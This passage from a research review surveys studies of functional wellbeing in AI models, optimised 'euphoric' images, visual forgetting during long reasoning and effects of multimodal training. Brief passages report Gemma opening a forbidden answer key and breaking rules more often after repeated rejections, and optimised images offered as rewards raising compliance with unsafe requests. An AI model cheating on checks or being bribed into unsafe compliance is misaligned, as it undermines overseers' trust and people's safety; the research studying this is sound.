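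### Choices between conversations, pictures and sounds

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) instead asks models about themselves. It studies functional wellbeing, the extent to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, and takes no position on whether the model is conscious. In the main method, as Williams describes it, researchers put two experiences into a model's context, such as transcripts of two conversations formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They collected these forced choices within sets of conversations, images and audio clips, for 56 models in total.

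From the choices, they estimated a utility for each experience. The model of choice they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives each option an average value $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. In its standard form, the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the standardised difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If one recording has an average of 0.8 and another −0.2, and both have a spread of 0.5, a model should choose the first about 92% of the time. The researchers also estimated a zero point that separates positive from negative experiences. In conversations, a user's positive personal reflection scored +2.30 and an attempt to break the model's safety rules −1.63.

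Models strongly preferred music to other sounds. According to IP Carrier (2026), a blog that summarises the findings, music had a median score near +0.8, while speech, vocal expressions, animal sounds, sound effects and environmental noise all had medians below zero. These scores can't be compared directly with those for conversations unless both came from the same set of choices, because sets fitted separately can have different scales. The scores also don't show whether the models preferred the recordings themselves or only the category, because a model might choose the words "a piece of music" over "traffic noise" just as often.

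The study's evidence about hidden states comes from probes in twelve open models, which were trained on the last token's hidden state to predict the average and spread of an experience's utility. Williams reports that these predictions matched the models' choices 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. The hidden states therefore contain nearly all the information needed to predict the preferences. But a probe could achieve this by recognising the topic. If a model reliably prefers gratitude to abuse, for example, the subject of the conversation is enough to predict its choice. The researchers did not steer along the probe's direction to see whether the choices changed.

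### Images optimised to be preferred

The same study produced inputs designed to score as high as possible, which the researchers call euphorics. For images, they used gradient-based optimisation. In simplified form, each step changes the pixels $x$ in the direction that makes the model more likely to prefer the image to an alternative $y$:

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x \log P_\theta(x \succ y)$$

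The step size is $\eta$, and the model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The images were 256 × 256 pixels. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a commentary on the study, reports that the optimisation started from random noise and ran for 500 steps. In Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an image's score began around −2, passed that of the best natural picture after about 75 steps and settled near +4.5. The finished images still look like noise to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a baby, or a Buddha in a garden.

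According to the commentary, when models ranked 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, they placed the optimised images above 97 to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". Williams writes that the study did not test preferences across modalities, but this may refer only to its main sets of experiences. The commentary also reports that the models' average self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale. The sentiment of their free answers rose by 0.48, on a scale the commentary does not explain, and the share of experiences that were not clearly negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%.

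In another experiment, three models chose repeatedly between four options without being told what each would show. One option led to images optimised to be liked, one to attractive natural pictures, one to unattractive ones and one to images optimised to be disliked. Over 100 rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the images optimised to be liked 61% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 78% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 82%, compared with 25% by chance. These images did not noticeably lower scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. Offering them as a reward for complying with unsafe requests raised compliance, but usually by less than five percentage points.

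The Center for AI Safety argues that the measures share a common factor, because the researchers optimised only the forced choices, yet self-reports and sentiment also changed. That is reasonable, but the common factor may simply be pleasant content. If a model interprets an image as kittens and a laughing baby, it should prefer the image, describe it warmly and report being happy. Giving a model its own description of the image as text would show whether the image adds anything.

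Images optimised for one model had little or no effect on others, according to the commentary. The descriptions alone don't explain this, since a recognisable photograph of kittens should have a similar effect on many models. The optimised patterns probably exploit details of a particular encoder and language model. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, emotion vectors transferred between models only after a rotation fitted to each pair, and a fixed image can't be adjusted in a comparable way.

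### Do images act more strongly than text?

The experiment in which models preferred an image to a cure for cancer compared optimised images with ordinary sentences, so it does not prove that images affect models more strongly than words. An optimiser can adjust each of the 196,608 colour values in a 256 × 256 image by a tiny amount and measure the effect, but it can only change a word by replacing it with another.

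The study also optimised text using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better attempts. One resulting string listed warm sunlight, fresh bread and good friends. In contrived settings, models preferred such a string to saving a human life, so they can rank optimised text, like the images, above outcomes that people consider far more important.

The fairest comparison uses soft prompts, which the study also produced. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed in the input sequence where word vectors would normally go. These vectors need not match any word, so an optimiser can adjust them continuously, as it can with pixels. Twenty-four vectors of 8,192 numbers each have exactly as many adjustable values as the image.

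In a model that receives images only as tokens in the text sequence, the best possible soft prompt with as many vectors as the image has tokens must do at least as well as the best possible image. Let $Z$ be the set of all such series of vectors, $I$ the subset that the encoder and projector can produce from an image, and $u$ the resulting utility. Then

$$\max_{z\in Z}u(z)\;\ge\;\max_{z\in I}u(z)$$

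because every series in $I$ is also in $Z$. This assumes that the model treats the positions of both kinds of input in the same way. In practice, an optimiser may not find the best soft prompt, so the comparison still has to be made by experiment. The Center for AI Safety's summary lists soft prompts alongside the optimised images but gives no scores for them. The high rank of the images is therefore good evidence that continuous optimisation is powerful, and weak evidence that images are.

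### Valence, preference and role-play

Williams asks whether any of these states functions as pleasure or displeasure does in people and animals, leaving aside the question of consciousness. He accepts that the states found in the studies meet some basic conditions: they can be positive or negative, vary in strength, arise during processing and respond predictably to the input. But other kinds of state meet the same conditions. A model could prefer an image without anything like enjoyment, or it could judge the image valuable. It could also be attributing happiness to someone else or playing a happy character.

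The evidence discussed so far does little to rule these out. Forced choices measure preferences almost by definition. Asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may lead it to play a character that can be. Since Claude's emotion vectors don't distinguish its own emotions from other people's, Williams considers them closer to beliefs about what someone is feeling.

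Williams also looks for the effects that valence has in animals. A negative state motivates an animal to end the state itself, as when a person takes a painkiller. Models in *AI Wellbeing* could end conversations with a special command, and they did so more often when the conversation had low utility. However, this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others, and the models may have learned to end inappropriate conversations for other reasons. The repeated choice of optimised images isn't conclusive evidence of valence either, because the model chose a picture rather than a change in its own state. Williams therefore compares the images to unusually attractive stimuli instead of drugs.

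A later study by Gilg and colleagues, which Williams discusses, steered models along a direction that tracked preferences between tasks. Steering changed Gemma-3-27B's choices as predicted but had no effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left the model's normal choices almost unchanged, and the preferences depended on which character the model was playing.

Two of the experiments that Williams proposes would be especially useful for images and sound. In one, a model presses buttons that raise, lower or don't change the activity along a supposed valence direction, without being told which button does what. If the state motivates the model, the model should learn to prefer the button that raises the activity, even when no picture or text distinguishes the buttons. In the other, researchers steer the model along the same direction and ask it to interpret ambiguous pictures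 or recordings. People and animals in a bad mood tend to interpret ambiguous things negatively. The same bias in a model would be better evidence of a mood than a changed answer about an angry face, although a model playing a gloomy character might show it too.

### Three tests of functional welfare

Jhaveri and colleagues take a more permissive view. They define functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviours that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. They don't require an underlying feeling, only that the concept helps predict behaviour. Critics object that developers can train a model to produce or suppress any sign of welfare, which would make the measurements meaningless. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that a change in all the related behaviours at once would be a change in functional welfare, while a single sign that training can remove by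 itself never measured it. They propose three tests:

- Several independent measures, such as self-reports, probes and behaviour, should change together.
- The state should predict behaviour in situations unlike the one that produced it.
- If training is meant to change the state, the trained and original models should still differ when given exactly the same conversation history.

The tests on Gemma 3 27B used only text, mostly repeated rejections of its answers. When its answers to ordinary requests had been rejected four times, another model rated the frustration in Gemma's replies at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations. Probe readings and self-reports also moved towards distress, but different measures showed the largest effect in different situations, so Gemma only partly passed the first test.

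The second test also had mixed results. The model broke rules in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, mostly because it opened a forbidden answer key more often. Higher readings on probes for frustration and desperation predicted rule-breaking. But steering the model towards desperation lowered rule-breaking by 4 percentage points, the same as steering it in a random direction. This is weak evidence against a causal role because the steering was mild. In the third test, all the versions fine-tuned to reduce frustration had lower probe readings than the original on identical histories and broke fewer rules. Most of this improvement also appeared after neutral histories, so it was not specific to frustration.

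The optimised images partly pass the first test, because they shifted choices, self-reports and sentiment. The small rise in compliance with unsafe requests is relevant to the second test, but the images served as a reward in that case, so the rise may only reflect the model's preference for them. The third test concerns training and does not apply to an image shown to a model with fixed weights.

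### After the stimulus has gone

A mood outlasts its cause, so one of the most useful things to measure would be whether a state persists after the image or sound that produced it is gone. In Xing and colleagues' steering tests, the face was still in the context when the model answered. The Center for AI Safety's summary, Williams's review and the commentary on *AI Wellbeing* mention no measurement taken after an image or recording had been removed. The repeated choices don't measure persistence either, because the models had to draw on earlier rounds that were still in the context.

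The closest measurement, by Jhaveri and colleagues, involves only text. They ended each conversation with a neutral turn after the rejections stopped. The frustration in the model's reply fell to near zero, but the model still reported elevated negative feelings on a standard psychological questionnaire. The rejections were still in the context, so the model may have answered by referring back to them. Deleting those exchanges before giving the questionnaire would rule this out, and the same test would work for a photograph or recording.

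## How long an image or sound keeps its influence within a conversation

An image or recording usually enters the context once, while text accumulates as the model writes and the user replies. Models attend less and less to the image tokens as an answer grows, which many researchers call visual forgetting. The term may be misleading, because the model may have taken what it needed from the image early on rather than lost information it still needs.

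### Why the image's share of attention falls

Attention weights add up to one, so every new token competes with the image tokens. Suppose the context holds $V$ image tokens, $T$ text tokens in the prompt and $t$ generated tokens. Before the weights are scaled to add up to one, an average text token contributes an amount $a$ to the total, and an average image token contributes $wa$. The image's share of the attention is then

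$$S(t)=\frac{waV}{waV+a(T+t)}=\frac{wV}{wV+T+t}$$

LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 tokens. If the prompt has 60 tokens and each image token gets a tenth of the attention of a text token ($w=0.1$), the image starts with 57.6/117.6, or 49%, of the attention. Its share falls to 9.3% after 500 generated tokens and to 2.7% after 2,000. In a conversation, $t$ also includes the user's later messages, so several short exchanges reduce the image's share as much as one long answer of the same total length.

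The prompt's share falls just as fast, from 51% to 2.8%, so the formula doesn't predict that an image will fade faster than text of the same age. However, a model can repeat the prompt's words as it writes. Most models can't generate new image tokens, so they can only restate an image by describing it, which preserves only the details they mention.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, measured the decline in Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked the model to describe photographs in enough detail for a painter who could not see them, a task that should require the image throughout. The image's share of attention fell roughly in proportion to $1/t$. The formula gives almost the same decline once $t$ is much larger than $wV+T$. In the example, doubling $t$ from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens nearly halves the share, from 5.2% to 2.7%, while doubling it from 50 to 100 lowers the share only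 from 34% to 26%.

The image's measured share of attention stopped falling when the text received nearly 100 times as much attention as the image, which left the image with a little over 1%. Under the formula, the share would keep falling if $w$ were constant. Huang and colleagues explain the plateau by a limit on how much earlier text the model effectively attends to, so that further text no longer raises the text's total attention.

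They also prove an upper limit on the share:

$$S(t)\le\frac{\beta}{\beta+\mu t},\qquad \beta=V e^{s_{\max}}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the highest attention score an image token can get, and $\mu$ is the minimum average contribution of a text token. If text tokens keep contributing at least $\mu$ on average, the image's share of attention must eventually approach zero. But at realistic lengths the bound can be too loose to be informative. With 576 image tokens, $s_{\max}=5$ and $\mu=1$, it still allows the image 98% of the attention after 2,000 tokens, so the measurements are better evidence of dilution than the theorem.

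Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, give a simpler argument. The average attention per token is one divided by the context length, so as the context grows, a fixed set of image tokens gets a smaller share of the attention unless the model concentrates on them. This is the formula with $w=1$.

Real models change how much they concentrate on the image. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that in eight models attention to the image first rises, peaks within a few tens of generated tokens and then declines. If $w$ were constant, attention would decline from the first token.

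The formula applies equally to audio tokens, but the measurements of this decline come from images and video.

### Whether longer reasoning harms perception

A smaller share of attention matters only if the answers get worse. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three models trained to reason step by step (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) at commas, full stops or line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. As the interruptions came later in the reasoning, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak.

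GPT-5 then classified 55% of Vision-R1's wrong answers as misreadings of the image and 33% as errors of logic. Most of the misreadings were recoverable, meaning that Vision-R1 had given the right answer at some earlier stopping point. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion is generous. Five independent guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time.

To test whether declining attention to the image was responsible, they showed the image again at four points in the reasoning or inserted sentences such as "I have to look back". In the example they plot, both methods sharply raised attention to the image. Showing the image again also raised final accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning, while inserting the sentences helped less.

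The most recent input must affect how strongly the model attends to the image, because dilution alone can't explain these jumps in attention. The inserted sentences add no image tokens, so with a constant $w$ they would slightly lower the image's share. Even a second copy of the image would raise that share only from 2.7% to 5.3% after 2,000 tokens.

Tian and colleagues conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental limit on reasoning about images. A gain of 1.5% is modest support for this, given that misreadings made up more than half of the errors. The gain may also have arisen because the model can use the question and its reasoning so far when it processes a copy of the image inserted mid-reasoning. It could not do this with the first copy if that copy came before the question. Inserting a written description at the same points would help show whether the model needed the image itself.

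### What training and memory methods recovered

Repeating an image lengthens the context and takes more computation, so researchers have looked for other ways to maintain its influence. Most of these use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Tian and colleagues added a reward for correctly judging, partway through the reasoning, whether statements about the image were true or false. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 2 to 4% higher on average than strong alternatives.

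Huang and colleagues instead changed the model's structure by adding a small branch to three layers. The branch attends only to the image features, so later text cannot reduce its attention to them. A learned gate controls how much of the branch's output enters the hidden state.

Ma and colleagues leave the model's original weights unchanged and insert 4, 8 or 16 extra vectors at selected points in the answer. A modified copy of the model computes these vectors from the whole context, including the image. Some vectors are meant to carry visual evidence and others intermediate conclusions, and a trained component chooses between the two kinds.

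In *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed only the training, giving extra weight to generated tokens whose hidden states resemble those of the image, especially towards the end of an answer. They had found that the ratio of late to early visual activity averaged 0.68 in correct answers and 0.53 in wrong ones. Question difficulty could also produce this difference, because harder questions tend to need longer answers and lead to more errors.

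The table compares average scores with those of the original model and of a version that received ordinary reinforcement learning without the new component.

| Method | Model and benchmarks | Original | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image branch of Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, eight mixed | 66.7 | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| Inserted vectors of Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, four on reasoning | 46.6 | 50.3 | 56.4 |
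| Reweighted training of Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six on mathematics | 50.0 | 63.8 | 66.6 |
| Reweighted training of Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, four on visual reasoning | 48.7 | 59.6 | 63.3 |

Ordinary training accounts for part of every gain, and for most of the gain in the last two rows. The new methods add about 3 to 6 points. For a second model, InternVL3-8B, Ma and colleagues report an average of 63.1, but the four individual scores average 59.6. Ordinary training reached 54.3.

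These additional points may not all come from reduced forgetting, because a model could also score higher by perceiving the image better from the start. Huang and colleagues report a relative improvement of 6% on the questions with the shortest answers and 27% on those with the longest, which is consistent with reduced forgetting. However, they compared against the original model, so these figures include the effect of ordinary training. Relative improvements also look larger where accuracy is low, since a gain of five points is about 6% of a starting accuracy of 80 but 25% of a starting accuracy of 20.

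Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, reward attention to the image directly. If $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ are the image's average shares of attention near the start and end of an answer, one of their rewards is

$$r=1+\mu_{\text{end}}-\mu_{\text{start}}$$

A model could increase this reward by attending less to the image at the start. The reward also uses attention only in the last layer. Sammani and Deligiannis found that removing all image tokens from the last five layers usually had little effect on accuracy, so attention there is a poor target for a reward.

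Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 58.3 to 62.2, with nearly half of the gain coming from one benchmark, MMVet. Another reward encourages the model to name visible objects and properties late in the answer. This may help because it puts the content of the image into the text, regardless of how much the model attends to the image.

A more direct approach is to reward the image's effect on what the model predicts. In *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) select the steps where the model is least certain of the next token. They compare its predictions over the following tokens with and without the image, and reward both larger differences and correct answers. They report higher accuracy than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward for correctness is essential because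 the image can also make a prediction worse.

### What happens when the image tokens are deleted

Sammani and Deligiannis interpret the decline in attention differently. In their view, the text tokens absorb the relevant image information early, after which the image tokens are redundant. To test this, they deleted the stored keys and values of every image token after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens, then let the model finish. They kept the keys and values of the text, including any image information those had absorbed. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the combinations they tested.

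| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, LogicVista | 55.1 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

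Deleting the image early considerably reduced accuracy on mathematics and logic problems. When the image was deleted after 200 tokens, most models came close to their original accuracy, which supports the idea that they no longer relied on it by then.

But many answers were already complete when the image was deleted at 300 tokens, so the deletion could not affect them. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench averaged 109 tokens. The test is more informative for Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, where many answers ran past 300 tokens. Deleting the image at that point still lowered accuracy by 4 points. If half of the answers were unfinished, the loss among those would be 8 points. The 2-billion-parameter version also wrote many long answers and lost only 0.2 points, but it had solved just 34% of the problems with the image.

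The results for video were similar, with exceptions. Deleting all video tokens after 50 generated tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the benchmark MMVU from 56.6% to 56.0%. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on MVBench fell from 68.0% to 62.5%. All the MVBench scores are multiples of 0.5%, so the researchers may have used only 200 questions, too few for small differences to be reliable.

Deleting the image tokens late doesn't show whether a model has absorbed everything it needs from them or has stopped using them too early, because its performance wouldn't drop in either case. Showing the image again is a better test, because it should help a model that has forgotten something but not one that has absorbed everything relevant. The 1.5% gain that Tian and colleagues found therefore points to some forgetting, although the cause of the gain is uncertain.

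Their models had also been trained for extended reasoning, whereas Sammani and Deligiannis asked for a brief explanation and did not test deletion beyond 300 tokens. Absorption could be enough for a short answer but not for a long one.

### Replacing the image in the middle of an answer

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test of the two readings. They built 800 pairs of similar images, such as two versions of a geometry diagram, for which the same question has different answers. They had a model reason about one image, then swapped in the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue.

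All 15 open models tested became less accurate when a second image replaced the first. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it received only the second image, but 34.1% after the replacement. The models did about equally well on each image separately, so the images themselves did not cause the drop. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, accuracy fell by 48 percentage points in the version trained for long reasoning and by 18 in the ordinary version.

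When the user asked the largest model to look again in a new turn, it reached 85.4%. The two contexts contained almost the same image and text, so dilution would leave the image with nearly the same small share of attention in both. The image information was still available, and the model used it when the user asked. Shi and colleagues found that the user's request raised attention to the image much more than the model's own sentence did. By contrast, Tian and colleagues saw a sharp rise after inserted sentences, but they tested other models and plotted a single example.

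The recovery shows that the model had not permanently lost access to the image. It does not show that attention alone was responsible, because asking for another check also implies that the first answer may be wrong. Making the same request without replacing the image would show how often the model abandons a correct answer.

The experiment also shows how strongly an earlier image can keep influencing a model through the model's own text. As Shi and colleagues describe the procedure, the model continues from the new image, the question and the written reasoning. If the software recomputes all the hidden states from this input, the old image can affect the model only through the written reasoning, so the test misses the effect of any information that was held only in the original hidden states.

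Researchers could separate forgetting from absorption more cleanly by asking, after a long answer, about a detail that played no part in the earlier reasoning. They would ask with the original image tokens in place, with those tokens deleted, and with the image shown again. A correct answer after deletion would mean the text tokens had absorbed the detail. If the model failed with the original tokens in place but succeeded when shown the image again, it would have forgotten the detail. If it failed only after deletion, it would still have been using the original image tokens.

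### How an early error persists

A model's misreading of an image can persist because the model's earlier answers remain in the conversation. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared five open models on a series of questions about an image, asked either with the earlier dialogue in the context or each on its own. With the dialogue, the rate of hallucination (claims that the image does not support) was 11.7 percentage points higher on one measure, and the answers covered 5.7 points less of the image's content. According to the researchers, the models repeated and extended their earlier claims instead of looking for new details.

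The dialogue also lengthens the context, so dilution could contribute. Replacing the model's earlier answers with neutral text of the same length would separate the two effects.

An error can also persist in the stored image tokens. Some software discards most of these tokens early and reuses the rest in every later turn. In an example from *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B read two street signs correctly when it kept all its image tokens. After an existing method called FastV discarded image tokens, the model swapped the "One Way" and "No Standing Anytime" signs and repeated the mistake in the next turn.

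The researchers attribute the repetition to the missing image tokens, but the model's first answer was presumably still in the context and may also have contributed. Restoring the discarded tokens while keeping that answer would test the effect of the text, and removing the answer without restoring the tokens would test the effect of the incomplete image.

Errors persist similarly in text-only conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined math word problems that a user revealed over several turns. Details that a model invented in one reply carried over into later replies and sometimes led to a wrong final answer. Leaving the model's earlier replies out of the context restored part of the lost accuracy. Once a model has described an image incorrectly, the error can therefore persist through the text alone.

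### Influence across later turns

The influence of older images can fade, but it can also last too long. *VisGym* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on visual tasks that require a series of actions. Performance improved with up to about four turns in the context, but fell with the full history. The researchers suggest that outdated observations become harmful. The history also contains the models' earlier actions, so the images may not be the only cause.

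Old material may keep influencing a model after it is deleted from the context. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents in a maze a good or bad example of the first four steps. One version kept only the six most recent steps in the context, so the example soon disappeared, but its quality still affected performance over the next 60 steps. This is probably because the example shaped the agent's first actions, which then served as examples for later ones. An image could have a lasting effect in the same way if it changed a model's early choices, but this experiment did not compare kinds of input.

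A limited literature search found no experiment that removes an image from a conversation and compares its effect on later behaviour with that of equivalent text. The studies of voices and emotional states discussed earlier do not make this comparison either, so it is unknown whether an image influences a model for longer than the same information in words.

Researchers could adapt the deletion experiment to compare images with text. They would give a model the same logic problem as either a diagram or a written description with a similar number of tokens, delete that input after the model had generated 200 tokens, and compare the loss of accuracy. For an angry voice, they could compare a recording with a transcript that notes the speaker sounded angry. They would remove the recording or transcript after one reply and compare the model's tone on an unrelated request, using the controls for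 durability described earlier.

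## What multimodal training changes in how a model handles text

If learning from images or sound has a lasting effect on how a model handles language, the effect should also appear when the input is only text. Researchers look for this effect by comparing text-only language models with the multimodal models built from them.

Text-only models learn a good deal about how things look and sound, so finding visual knowledge in a multimodal model isn't enough to show that multimodal training changed how it handles text.

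### What text-only models already represent

In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) compared Qwen3 language models, trained only on text, with two encoders trained without text: DINOv2 for images and BEATs for natural sounds. They gave the language model a caption and the encoder the matching picture or recording, then measured how many nearest neighbours the two representations shared.

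They also had the language model continue each caption for 128 tokens and averaged its hidden states over all layers and generated tokens. These averages shared more neighbours with the encoders than the hidden states for the caption alone did. Asking the 32-billion-parameter model to "see" what the caption described raised the overlap with the image encoder and lowered it with the sound encoder. Asking it to "hear" the scene had the opposite effect.

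Asking the model to see what a caption described raised the overlap only through the text it then wrote. In the hidden states for the caption alone, the request lowered the overlap. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the model normally wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see the dish, the model described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other foods. Adding ten random visual words to a caption lowered the overlap, so the details had to fit the scene.

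Text-only models therefore contain some information about how things look, and a prompt can bring it into their output. In one test, Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%. If a multimodal model does slightly better than a text-only model on a visual question posed in words, a better prompt might give the text-only model the same improvement.

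### Knowing that a dog is a mammal

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on images improves a model's grasp of categories. It compares seven matched pairs of models, including Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Vicuna with LLaVA-1.5.

The TaxonomiGQA test turns questions about images into questions about text. Software wrote descriptions of 1,342 scenes from lists of the objects in them. Each original question was about one object, such as whether the scene contained a dog. The researchers replaced "dog" with broader categories (canine, mammal, vertebrate, animal). For every question, they also wrote four versions with a wrong category, such as fruit. A model received credit only if it answered the question and all four of these versions correctly, which random guessing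 would achieve about 3% of the time.

The researchers calculated three scores. Suppose a model answers correctly for "dog", "canine", "mammal" and "animal" but not for "vertebrate". Its overall accuracy is 4/5. Its conditional accuracy is 3/4, because that score counts only the broader categories, and only for questions the model answered correctly in their original form. Its hierarchical consistency is 0, because that score requires the whole chain to be correct.

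The multimodal model did better in six of the seven pairs, all except the LLaVA-1.5 pair, even though neither model received an image. Most of the multimodal models scored close to chance when given the questions without the descriptions, so they had not simply memorised the answers from the original dataset. They may still have benefited from practice at answering questions about scenes. Conditional accuracy reduces this problem because it excludes questions that a model failed in their original form.

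The multimodal models might have learned more about categories, or become better at using what the text models already knew. To test the first possibility, Qin and colleagues asked the models directly about 276 pairs of concepts, for example whether a cat is a feline or a vehicle. Most matched text and multimodal models did about equally well, although the Llama models differed.

The researchers also compared the vectors that each model uses to turn hidden states into words, after a transformation that makes relations between categories easier to measure. They calculated the similarities between pairs of concepts in each model, and the two sets of similarities had correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. Both kinds of model matched WordNet, a database of relations between words, about equally well (0.38 to 0.43). In the lookup tables for input words, multimodal training never brought words closer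 to their broader categories, and in Qwen2.5 it moved them slightly further away.

These representational tests cover only the two ends of the model. The experiments by Paraselli and colleagues described earlier found stored facts in the small networks between those ends, where training could have changed knowledge without altering the word vectors. The direct questions involve the whole model, but most models answered them well, which left little room for improvement. The results are therefore good evidence against a large change in knowledge but weaker evidence against a small one.

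Differences did appear when the words were in context. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the researchers compared the hidden state of "dog" in the description with that of the category in the question:

$$\Delta=\cos(h_{\text{dog}},h_{\text{mammal}})-\max_j\cos(h_{\text{dog}},h_{\text{wrong},j})$$

They then estimated how well $\Delta$ predicted the probability $p$ of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\Delta$$

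A positive $b$ means the model is more likely to be right when "dog" is closer to "mammal" than to any wrong category. The relation was positive at most layers in both models and often stronger in the multimodal one. It was much weaker when the researchers used the average of the wrong categories instead of the closest one.

In another analysis, Qin and colleagues took the last hidden state for each question and kept only the two directions along which these states varied most. A straight line separated questions with a correct category from those with a wrong one more cleanly in the multimodal model than in the text-only model. All these questions had the answer "no", so the line could not be separating "yes" from "no". However, the text-only model may separate the questions equally well along directions that the analysis left out. The researchers acknowledge that neither analysis shows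 what causes the better answers.

The researchers also tested whether conditional accuracy was related to how much a category's members look alike. Horses resemble other equines, for example, while vertebrates have little visible in common. Visual similarity predicted the multimodal model's conditional accuracy with a coefficient of 0.52 (standard error 0.19), compared with 0.23 (0.17) for the text-only model. The researchers conclude that the link is specific to the multimodal model, but the difference of 0.29 between the coefficients is barely larger than its standard error of about 0.25. They also analyzed only categories on which the multimodal model did better, so the result is tentative and needs further research.

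### Counting shapes from coordinates

A model that uses its knowledge of categories better after training on images may still be unable to picture a scene described in words. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, tested this with short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums. Each line of code gives the end points of one edge, and the edges appear in random order. Given either the code or the finished picture, a model has to count both the rectangles and the trapeziums correctly.

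The difference between the shapes is obvious in the picture but not in the code. In one example, two edges meet at (79.01, 1.54) and run to (1.03, 0.00) and (77.98, 53.53). The vectors along them are (−77.98, −1.54) and (−1.03, 51.99). Their dot product is about 0.25, which is practically zero for vectors of this length, so the corner is a right angle. All the trapeziums have two equal slanting sides, so one right angle is enough to identify a rectangle.

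Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, the multimodal counterparts of Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, did well on the pictures, but on the code they did about as poorly as the text-only models. Neither solved examples nor step-by-step reasoning gave the multimodal models an advantage. With reasoning, the largest model often found the total number of shapes by following edges around closed loops, but it could not tell what kind of shape each one was.

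The hidden states gave the same result. Probes predicted the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the code about equally well in both kinds of model. A second test used linear maps to match each program's hidden state to the right picture among 256, with the pictures represented by DINOv2. Both kinds of model did better than a version with random weights, but the multimodal ones were not consistently better. The pattern was the same for real photographs and their captions.

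Singh and colleagues conclude that standard training teaches a model to attend to pictures but not to visualise text. These models clearly didn't improve, but a model could also solve the task by calculating the angles, as in the example above. Poor arithmetic may therefore also contribute to the low scores, and a model that succeeded might have learned to calculate instead of to visualise.

They then tried to teach the skill directly with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own hidden states. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher copy stayed fixed and received the picture, while the student copy received only the code. At the position where the answer would begin, training moved the student's hidden state at each of the $L$ layers towards the teacher's:

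$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|\frac{h_\ell^{\text{code}}}{\|h_\ell^{\text{code}}\|}-\frac{h_\ell^{\text{picture}}}{\|h_\ell^{\text{picture}}\|}\right\|^2$$

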